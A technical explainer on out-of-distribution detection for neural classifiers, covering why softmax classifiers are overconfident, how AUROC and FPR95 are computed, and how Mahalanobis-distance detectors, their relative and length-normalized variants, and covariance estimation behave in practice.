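# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by feature distance and density

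## What the detectors do and how their success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine learning model's training data. It is needed because a trained model produces an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything it was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, labels users' selfies as dishes. Its other example is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control in a scene unlike any in its training data. Many detectors use distance or density. They measure how far an input's internal representation lies from the training data, or how probable the input is under a model fitted to that data.

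### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore add up to one, and unless the designers add a class for "none of these", all of the probability goes to the listed classes, even when the input belongs to none of them.

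*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that can only tell cats from dogs and is given a picture of an airplane. If its logits are 4 for cat and 0 for dog, softmax gives cat a probability of about 98%. Logits of 14 and 10 would give the same result because softmax depends only on the difference between them. It therefore discards any information about the airplane that the overall level of the logits might contain.

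One might still hope for an unsure answer, somewhere near 50–50. Sometimes that happens, but Bayes' theorem shows why it need not. In the form that Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, uses, it reads

P(cat | x) = p(x | cat) · P(cat) / p(x)

where p(x | cat) is the density of the input x among cat pictures, P(cat) is the share of cats overall, and p(x) is the density of x among all pictures of either class. Let cats and dogs be equally common, and let the airplane picture have a density of 10⁻⁹ among cats and 10⁻¹² among dogs (invented numbers, both minute next to those of ordinary pet pictures). Such a picture practically never occurs in either class. But the ratio between the two densities is a thousand to one, so the correct answer to "cat or dog?" is cat, with 99.9% confidence. Dividing by p(x) has removed the one quantity that would have given the airplane away, and better calibration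 on cats and dogs would not bring it back.

Bishop also describes an older safeguard, the reject option. The system classifies an input if the largest class probability reaches a chosen level and otherwise rejects it, for instance by passing a doubtful medical image to a human expert. This works well where classes overlap, as with an image halfway between "normal" and "tumour", but it doesn't help with the airplane at 99.9%. Modern research on the problem nonetheless began with the largest softmax probability as its baseline, according to Yang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues find it still competitive on current benchmarks. Distance and density detectors use signals other than this probability.

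### Features, scores and thresholds

Each layer of a neural network outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. In this literature, the "feature" or "embedding" of an input is usually the vector from the layer just before the logits, often several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. The network is then an extractor that turns a picture into a feature, followed by a small classification layer that turns the feature into logits.

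These detectors compare learned features rather than the images themselves. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input can be close to the others pixel by pixel and still be far from them in a learned representation. The choice of space therefore matters as much as the choice of distance.

A detector reduces all of this to a single number, the score. In this report, a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input. Many papers use the opposite sign and report a "confidence" that is high for familiar inputs, so the sign is worth checking before copying a formula. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines a detector as a score function together with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system abstains; otherwise it returns the classifier's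 answer. Abstaining can mean declining to answer, calling a person, or, as Bishop suggested for the reject option, passing the input to a slower and more sophisticated system.

Every threshold is a compromise, because raising it spares users needless refusals but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, calls the chosen value a "working point", a useful reminder that the same score can be used with many thresholds.

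### What counts as unfamiliar

A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input comes from a different one. A very odd cat photograph from the same source as the training set is therefore still in-distribution. Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from outlier detection because an outlier may simply come from a sparse region of the training distribution. A detector that receives one picture at a time cannot check where it came from, so it has to use the picture's oddness as a proxy for being OOD.

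The distribution of new inputs can differ from the training distribution in two main ways. In a semantic shift, some inputs belong to new classes. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but something else about the inputs changes, such as the style, lighting or sensor. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. If a system has no bicycle class, a bicycle is a pure semantic shift. A familiar street at night is a pure covariate shift for a system trained only on daytime images, and accuracy may well drop even though the correct labels stay the same. In medicine, covariate shift often comes from a different hospital, scanner protocol or patient group.

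Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues report that most work aims to detect only new classes, because a good classifier should recognize a cat in a drawing as well as in a photograph, and refusing to classify the drawing would be a failure. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where designers may want answers only on inputs that closely match the training data. To cover both cases, they define unfamiliar inputs as those to which the model cannot generalize, or to which its designers do not want it to. That definition seems right, but it depends on the purpose of the system, so someone has to decide which shifts the detector should flag before choosing test data. This decision cannot be made from the detector's scores. New classes also change the distribution of inputs, so a method built for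 one kind of shift tends to react to the other.

The boundary between the two kinds is also unclear. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that beach and snow are only backgrounds in some datasets but are categories in ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labeled images. It measures shift in graded levels rather than as present or absent. The usual shorthand is coarser, with "near OOD" for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data and "far OOD" for those that hardly resemble it. Near cases are generally harder to detect.

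In practice, researchers pick one dataset as familiar and another, with no classes in common, as unfamiliar. Five image datasets come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 contains small color pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, such as dogs, horses, trucks and ships.
- CIFAR-100 contains pictures of the same size in a hundred other, finer classes.
- SVHN contains digits from house numbers in street photographs, also at 32 by 32 pixels.
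- ImageNet, in its common version, contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them animal breeds and everyday objects.
- NINCO contains photographs of things outside those 1,000 categories, which its makers checked by hand because earlier test sets had turned out to include ImageNet objects.

For a network with CIFAR-10 as its training data, CIFAR-100 is the standard near case and SVHN the standard far one.

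Related work also appears under the names "anomaly detection", "novelty detection" and "open-set recognition". These fields developed separately and differ mostly in their test protocols. For example, tests of open-set recognition usually split a single dataset into known and unknown classes, while tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection add a second dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that both address the same problem of detecting new classes.

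### Two families of detector

The first family of detectors uses a network's features. The builder runs the training set through the network once and stores either the resulting feature vectors or a summary of them, such as a mean and spread for each class. The detector then measures how far a new input's features lie from what was stored. It may use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, or the distance to the closest training features. Other detectors fit a probability density to the training features and treat low density, like large distance, as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they are added to a trained network without retraining it, so its class predictions don't change. But they can use only the information that the features retain, and a network trained to separate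 cats from dogs may not retain what distinguishes an airplane.

The second family models the raw input without using the classifier. The builder trains a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data, to give the training examples as high a likelihood as possible. This requires no class labels. The score of a new input is its negative log-likelihood under the model. This score is meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so a model that puts a lot of it on pictures like the training pictures has less left for everything else. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated that several kinds of generative model can in practice give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

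The idea of refusing to predict where the density of training inputs is low is much older than deep learning. In 1992, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* described a classifier that used density estimation to reject classes absent from training, and tested it on a NASA fault-diagnosis task. Most later work instead treats Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, as the origin, and Nalisnick and colleagues also trace the idea to it. Engineers in industry had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He proposed fitting a density to the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low, since the network probably had too few examples there to learn from. He tested this procedure on the monitoring of oil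 flow in pipelines.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Most published results report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

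A detector might give five familiar pictures the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five unfamiliar ones the scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Pairing each unfamiliar picture with each familiar one gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The unfamiliar picture with score 4 scores higher than three familiar ones, those with 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The unfamiliar picture therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which is an AUROC of 84%. A tied pair would count as half.

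The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve comes from sliding the threshold upward:

| Accept scores up to | Familiar pictures accepted | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Plotting the share of familiar pictures accepted (vertical) against the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted (horizontal) gives a staircase. The area under it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.84, the same figure as before.

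For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the familiar pictures. Accepting four out of five would be only 80%, so the threshold has to be 8, which accepts all five. Three of the five unfamiliar pictures (4, 6 and 7) then get through, and FPR95 is 60%. The detector's AUROC of 84% sounds respectable even though the detector misses 60% of the unfamiliar pictures at this threshold. The high FPR95 depends on a single familiar picture. If its score were 5.5 instead of 8, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, while FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. With thousands of test pictures, no single one has that much influence, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the most unusual few percent of the familiar data. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

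The "false positive" in FPR95 confuses people because "positive" here means familiar. Some authors instead count unfamiliar inputs as positives, which makes FPR95 the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the ten-score example above, the detector must flag every picture scoring 4 or higher to catch all five unfamiliar ones. This also flags the familiar pictures scoring 5 and 8, so its FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

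Both measures require test inputs already known to be familiar or unfamiliar. Familiar data alone is enough to choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, but measuring how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts requires examples of them, and a builder rarely knows in advance what those will be. A published AUROC therefore applies only to a particular pair of datasets, and a high AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not guarantee a high one for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

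## Fitting class Gaussians and computing the Mahalanobis distance

The best-known feature-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix that records how features vary around those means. Lee, Lee and colleagues applied it to ordinary neural classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz still find it competitive in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), although its success varies a lot between networks.

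### The procedure

The builder needs a trained classifier, its training inputs and their class labels.

1. Run each training input x through the network and record its feature z, a vector of d numbers.
2. For each class c, average the features of its training inputs to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix S from all these differences together. Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th differences.
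4. Invert S.
5. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from its feature z to each class mean, and keep the smallest as the score:

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The first four steps happen once. Lee and colleagues used a network with 512 features, so a detector for CIFAR-10 stores ten means and a 512 by 512 matrix and no longer needs the training images.

Step 4 fails if S has no inverse, which happens when the training features don't vary at all along some direction. This is always the case when there are fewer training inputs than dimensions. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often has no inverse in practice, and that the usual remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions without variance. As a result, an input that differs from the training data only along those directions gets no extra distance.

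Shrinkage keeps every direction by mixing S with a covariance that is equally wide all round:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α (tr S / d) I

Here tr S / d is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes this for text classifiers with very few examples per class. It also describes the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which picks the α that minimizes the expected squared error against the true covariance.

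### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each feature vector has two components, two classes have means (0, 0) and (6, 0), and their shared covariance is diag(1, 0.04). Within each class, the standard deviation is then 1 horizontally and 0.2 vertically. The inverse covariance is diag(1, 25), so the squared Mahalanobis distance gives a squared vertical difference 25 times the weight of a squared horizontal one.

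| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | D² to (0, 0) | D² to (6, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 25 | 61 | 25 |

The point (0, 1) is closer to the mean than (2, 0) in Euclidean distance, but it is five standard deviations away, in a direction where training features vary little, while (2, 0) is only two standard deviations away. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes the covariance to diag(0.952, 0.088). The squared Mahalanobis distance then goes from 25 to about 11.4 for (0, 1) and from 4 to about 4.2 for (2, 0), so (0, 1) still scores higher, but by much less.

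### Why the classes share one covariance

Lee and colleagues justified the method through Gaussian discriminant analysis, an old kind of classifier that models the features of each class as a Gaussian and applies Bayes' theorem. If every class has the same covariance S, the logarithm of a class's share times its density is, up to a constant,

μ_cᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log P(c) − ½ zᵀS⁻¹z

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem divides by the total. The remaining terms form a linear function of z, as do the logits in a softmax layer. If each class had its own covariance, the last term would not cancel and the function would not be linear.

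Lee and colleagues inferred that features trained with a softmax layer might follow such Gaussians. This does not have to be true, since other distributions also lead to linear logits. They did find that assigning test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer, which supports the idea. However, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of real feature vectors clearly violate the Gaussian assumption, and proposes rescaling the vectors.

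The distance includes the canceled term, so it can differ between inputs that have the same class probabilities. In the two-dimensional example, the vertical coordinate appears only in that term. With equally common classes, the points (0, 1) and (0, 100) therefore both get a probability of 99.999998% for the left-hand class, but their squared distances are 25 and 250,000.

None of this shows that the classes actually share a covariance. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper and published its reviews, complained that the authors gave no reason for the choice. One practical reason is the amount of data. A covariance matrix in 512 dimensions has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a matrix estimated from a single class could not be inverted. All 50,000 training images together are enough to estimate one shared matrix.

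Pooling does not always help, though. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, compared shared and separate covariance matrices on a network with 2,048 features, trained on CIFAR-10. The shared matrix gave a higher AUROC than separate matrices when the unfamiliar images came from SVHN (91.1% versus 89.3%), but a lower one when they came from CIFAR-100 (78.2% versus 85.9%). Euclidean distance to the class means beat both, with 93.0% on SVHN and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, but did worse than either on other pairs of datasets. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that no version is best everywhere.

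### The 2018 experiments

The results that made the method famous came from more than the basic distance. Lee and colleagues added two refinements.

The first alters the input before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean, works out how the distance to it would change with each pixel value, and shifts each value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the distance. This moves both familiar and unfamiliar pictures toward the training data, but it also separates the two groups better. The same NIPS reviewer objected that the paper did not explain why.

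The second refinement is a layer ensemble. It fits means and a covariance at several depths of the network, not just at the last feature layer, and takes a weighted sum of the resulting distances, with one weight per layer. The weights are learned by logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart, from examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

For a 34-layer residual network (ResNet) with CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN as unfamiliar, Lee and colleagues' figures come to:

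| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| The same with input perturbation | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| The same with layer ensemble | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| The same with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

ODIN, the leading method at the time, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and perturbs the input to raise the largest probability. The basic Mahalanobis distance beat the plain softmax probability here but not ODIN. The full version beat ODIN on every pair of datasets, by the widest margins when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. In that setting, when the unfamiliar pictures were scene photographs from LSUN, a second type of network (DenseNet) wrongly accepted 58.8% of them with ODIN and 8.6% with the full Mahalanobis score.

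Lee and colleagues also tested the score on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the classifier fail. For one strong attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the score achieved an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector.

For each test, they chose the layer weights and perturbation size using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the unfamiliar dataset that the detector would then be tested on. This is a problem because a builder who already has such images can train a classifier to recognize them. The NIPS reviewer called this "a typical toy problem of two class classification".

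Lee and colleagues had anticipated the objection and repeated the experiments with adversarial versions of the familiar images in place of the unfamiliar ones. They wrote that performance held up, which was true for many dataset pairs but not all. For CIFAR-10 against LSUN on the ResNet, AUROC went from 99.7% to 99.5%. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN on the same type of network, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, and FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

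A harsher test is to tune on one unfamiliar dataset and test on another. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) did this in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, using SVHN for tuning. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC against LSUN dropped from 98.2% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. Networks trained on SVHN lost almost nothing in the equivalent test, so a builder can't know in advance how large the drop will be.

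Later work mostly uses only the last feature layer. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) and *MahaVar* (2026) both define the score this way. Without the perturbation, this version needs no unfamiliar examples for tuning, and its result in the 2018 experiment is 93.9%, not 99.1%.

### Which directions do the work

The distance has another form that shows where a high score comes from. Every covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors u₁ to u_d, along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. If yᵢ is the coordinate of z − μ_c along uᵢ, then

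D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.04. For familiar inputs, each term in the squared distance averages about 1, however small the variance along its direction. Hundreds of directions in which the training features barely vary can therefore contribute more to the squared distance than the few in which they vary a lot.

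Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that the method works because of these low-variance directions. They began by doubting the shared covariance. A softmax layer compares features mainly by angle, so the classes tend to spread outward from the origin like spokes, and one common ellipse fits that pattern badly. The detector performed well despite the poor fit.

To find out why, Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on the first nine, the same as on all 512, but only 20.5% on the rest. The 503 low-variance directions were better for detecting SVHN, with an AUROC of 94.1%, as good as the full Mahalanobis distance. The first nine gave 88.1%, and ordinary distance gave 89.3%. When Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the classes and measured the distance to a single Gaussian fitted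 to all the features, the AUROC was still 93.9%.

So on this network, most of the useful signal was in directions that the classifier hardly uses. This undercuts the original justification that the score is a by-product of classification. It also explains why Kamoi and Kobayashi improved detection in most cases by combining the distance with ODIN, which relies on the class probabilities.

Janiak and colleagues repeated this test on a range of modern image models, with ImageNet as the familiar data, computing the score from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. One vision transformer, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, did best mainly with its low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would predict. Other models came close to their best result with a small number of high-variance directions, and some needed nearly all directions.

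Unlike Kamoi and Kobayashi, *ReMaD* (2026) treats the low-variance directions as noise that dividing by λᵢ magnifies. It computes the distance using only the highest-variance directions, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, or 95% when the variance is spread over many directions. Either view can be right, depending on the network and the amount of data. The low-variance directions may carry the signal, but a limited training set also does the most harm there.

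### Estimation error in high dimensions

The formula uses S in place of the true covariance, but S is an estimate from a finite sample. We can calculate the resulting error exactly for a single Gaussian fitted to n points in d dimensions.

Let m be the mean of the n points and S their covariance, with the usual division by n − 1. Rescaling the coordinates so that the true covariance is the identity I leaves all the distances unchanged. The matrix (n − 1)S then follows a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and its inverse follows an inverse Wishart distribution. The mean of an inverse Wishart with ν degrees of freedom is I/(ν − d − 1), which here is I/(n − d − 2). Multiplying by n − 1 gives

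E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) · I

provided that n is larger than d + 2. On average, then, the estimated inverse is too large.

Now take a fresh familiar point z, one that played no part in the fit. The difference z − m has covariance (1 + 1/n) I, because z contributes I and the estimated mean contributes I/n. It is also independent of S. Its expected squared distance is therefore

E[D²] = d · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

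When the mean and covariance are estimated from n = 5,000 samples with d = 512 features, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a new point drawn from the same Gaussian is 512 × 1.0002 × 4,999/4,486, or about 571. For n = 1,000, it is 512 × 1.001 × 999/486, or about 1,053. With the true mean and covariance, it would be 512.

The distances of the fitted points are not inflated in this way. Their average squared distance is the trace of S⁻¹ times the average of (zᵢ − m)(zᵢ − m)ᵀ. That average is S times (n − 1)/n, so the result is d(n − 1)/n, or about 512 in both cases. Fresh points have larger distances because S is too small in directions where the fitted points happened to vary little, and fresh points vary more in those directions on average.

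A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted points would reject more than half of fresh familiar inputs at n = 5,000 and practically all of them at n = 1,000, so it has to be set on held-out data. Pooling the classes to estimate one covariance matrix helps a great deal. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if the features were Gaussian, a separate matrix for each class would give fresh familiar inputs a mean squared distance of 571. A matrix shared by all ten classes would reduce it to about 517.

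Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects for inflated distances, but it does not fix the ranking of inputs. Inflation alone would not change AUROC, because unfamiliar points get inflated distances too. However, errors in S⁻¹ also scatter the scores. With the exact covariance in 512 dimensions, familiar squared distances have a standard deviation of 32, and shifting a point by 8 units in any direction adds 64 on average, or two standard deviations. When S is estimated from n points, this separation shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − d/n), to 1.9 standard deviations for 5,000 points and 1.4 for 1,000. This loss may make near inputs harder to detect, though far inputs remain easy to detect.

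Maciejewski and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 dimensions. After a fit to 5,000 points, an unfamiliar point needed an unsquared distance above about 62 to stand out from new familiar points. After a fit to 20,000, the threshold was about 50. In a harder test with two familiar classes and 1,000 training points in each, AUROC fell to about 50%. This case is extreme because 2,000 points cannot give an invertible shared covariance in 2,000 dimensions. With 10,000 points per class, detection recovered to near the level of a method based on neighboring points.

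When more data is not available, the standard remedy is shrinkage. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (2025) develops a form of it for sample sizes only a few times larger than the dimension. Shrinkage raises the smallest estimated variances, which are the most likely to be too low. But on a network like Kamoi and Kobayashi's, the directions with the smallest variances also contain most of the signal, so too much shrinkage would weaken the detector.

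## Correcting the Mahalanobis distance for shared directions and feature length

The Mahalanobis distance adds up an input's deviations over every feature direction. Many of these directions may vary in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so that they add only noise, and the length of the feature vector may affect the score more than its direction does. Both problems have simple corrections that don't require retraining the network, but these don't help every network, and some make detection worse.

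### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed fitting one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. If this background Gaussian has mean μ₀ and covariance S₀, its squared distance is D₀² = (z − μ₀)ᵀS₀⁻¹(z − μ₀). Writing D_c² for the usual squared distance to class c, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

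R(x) = min over c of (D_c² − D₀²)

This is a likelihood ratio in disguise. The log density of a Gaussian is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant that depends only on its covariance. Subtracting the background log density from that of class c therefore gives

log p_c(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ (D_c² − D₀²) + ½ log(det S₀ / det S)

The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by R ranks them by how much better the best class fits them than the background does. Ren and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on likelihood ratios between generative models.

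To see what the subtraction removes, take one direction that is uncorrelated with the others. Suppose the features have variance s² along it within each class, and the class means have variance b². The background Gaussian then has variance s² + b², and the direction contributes

(z − μ_c)²/s² − (z − μ₀)²/(s² + b²)

where z, μ_c and μ₀ now stand for single coordinates. If all classes have the same mean along this direction, then b is zero, μ_c equals μ₀, and the two terms cancel for every input. If the class means are far apart, the second term is small and most of the class distance remains. The relative distance thus keeps the directions that separate the classes and drops the ones that the classes share.

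Subtracting the background distance helped when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 was the unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues split the ordinary distance by eigen-direction and found that CIFAR-10 images deviated more than familiar test images only along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two sets looked alike along the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total distance. After the subtraction, those remaining directions contributed almost nothing, and the AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. However, the largest softmax probability already gave about 80% on the same task.

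Dropping the later eigen-directions by hand works nearly as well as the relative distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed computing the distance from only some of the directions, and in Ren and colleagues' test this peaked at 79.72% with the top 76. However, choosing 76 required the unfamiliar images, while the relative distance has nothing to tune.

### What the subtraction costs

Ren and colleagues also built a simulation with 1,024 independent directions and two familiar classes. The class means were at −1 and +1 along the first direction and were the same along all the others, and the standard deviation was 0.25 everywhere. The unfamiliar points had means of −3 and +3 along the first direction.

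An unfamiliar point is then about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the squared distances of familiar points have a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,024), or about 45, because of the other 1,023 directions. A normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.13%. The relative distance cancels this noise, and its AUROC was 100%.

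The simulation favors the method because the unfamiliar points differ from the familiar ones only along directions in which the classes also differ. If the unfamiliar points were shifted by eight standard deviations along one of the shared directions, the plain distance would still reach about 83%, but the relative distance would cancel the shift along with the noise and fall to near 50%.

Real unfamiliar inputs can be of this kind. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's SVHN test, a single Gaussian fitted to all the features did about as well as the class distances. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 52.88% for such a Gaussian. The relative distance subtracts the distance under this Gaussian, which is close to useless on that near pair but can be a good detector of far inputs, so the subtraction loses some of the ability to detect far inputs.

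*Mahalanobis++* shows this trade-off in a comparison of 44 ImageNet networks. On the two near datasets, the relative distance lowered the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8%. On the three far datasets, the reported averages imply a slight rise, from about 29% to 30.5%. The rise was much larger for some networks. With a ResNet-50, FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 61.2% on the far datasets, although it fell from 75.5% to 64.6% on the near ones.

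### Bacterial genomes and fine-tuned transformers

The largest gain that Ren and colleagues report for a network trained from scratch came from genomics. The inputs were DNA sequences of 250 base pairs, with ten classes of bacteria treated as familiar and sixty others as unfamiliar. The plain distance barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 53.10%. The relative distance reached 68.98%, and the largest softmax probability reached 66.53%.

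The plain distance had worked better earlier in training. After 50,000 steps, the network classified 82.20% of test sequences correctly, and the plain distance had an AUROC of 66.19%. By step 500,000, accuracy had risen to 85.71% and the AUROC had dropped to 53.10%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then leveled off.

A second network, a BERT-style model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences and then fine-tuned to classify them, showed the same drift. The plain distance peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning but fell to 55.87% by the end, when the relative distance scored 72.04%. The early peak was the highest of these figures, but a builder without unfamiliar sequences to test on could not have known to stop there. The relative distance was more practical here because it still worked after the usual practice of training until accuracy levels off.

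Fine-tuning can also remove the need for the correction. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, before and after fine-tuning on the familiar dataset. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Pretrained only | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% |
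| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Pretrained only | 84.88% | 89.73% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned | 99.87% | 98.82% |

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few directions that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, so the relative distance has little to subtract. They did not test this directly, but it fits a later finding by Janiak and colleagues that the relative distance helped most on networks that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The genomics model is a counterexample, since the plain distance performed much worse than the relative distance even after fine-tuning.

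### Why short features score as familiar

If features followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length. For a class with mean μ and covariance S, the squared length has mean tr S + ‖μ‖² and variance 2 tr(S²) + 4 μᵀSμ. For example, with variance 1 in each of 1,024 directions and a class mean 20 units from the origin, the squared length averages 1,424 with a standard deviation of about 60, so nearly all features have lengths between 35 and 40.

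Real features are often very different from this. *Mahalanobis++* finds that feature lengths in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, vary strongly both between and within classes, with long tails. Length also affects the score, as inputs with longer features got larger Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not.

The invented Gaussian above shows how a short feature can look familiar. A typical familiar feature deviates slightly from the class mean in each of 1,024 directions, so its squared distance to the mean is about 1,024. A vector of zeros lacks these deviations, and its squared distance is only the squared length of the mean, 20² = 400. It therefore scores as more familiar than a typical member of the class. An unfamiliar feature at right angles to the mean with a squared length of 1,500 would score 1,500 + 400 = 1,900 and be easy to detect. Halving its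 length would reduce the score to 375 + 400 = 775, well below that of a typical familiar input.

The same thing happened on SwinV2-B when Müller and Hein, who developed Mahalanobis++, rescaled the features of only the unfamiliar images. The detector accepted none of these images at twice their original feature length, and all of them from about half the original length down to zero.

This explains why the plain distance fails on some images that should be easy to detect. NINCO includes 17 kinds of synthetic images, such as black or other single-color ones, as basic tests. Images with so little variation tend to produce weak activations and therefore short features. A detector fails a test if it wrongly accepts at least 10% of the images at the usual threshold. The plain distance failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP vision transformer, which was pretrained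 to match images with captions.

Neither short nor long features reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Some earlier work found that unfamiliar inputs typically have shorter features than familiar ones, but on the off-the-shelf networks in *Mahalanobis++*, the unfamiliar natural photographs in NINCO often had longer features than ImageNet photographs.

### Normalizing to unit length

*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature by its length, z/‖z‖, before estimating the class means and the shared covariance, and does the same to each new input. For example, the features (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). The detector then uses only direction, so an input can no longer pass as familiar just because its feature is short. The number of failed synthetic-image tests fell to zero on all three networks.

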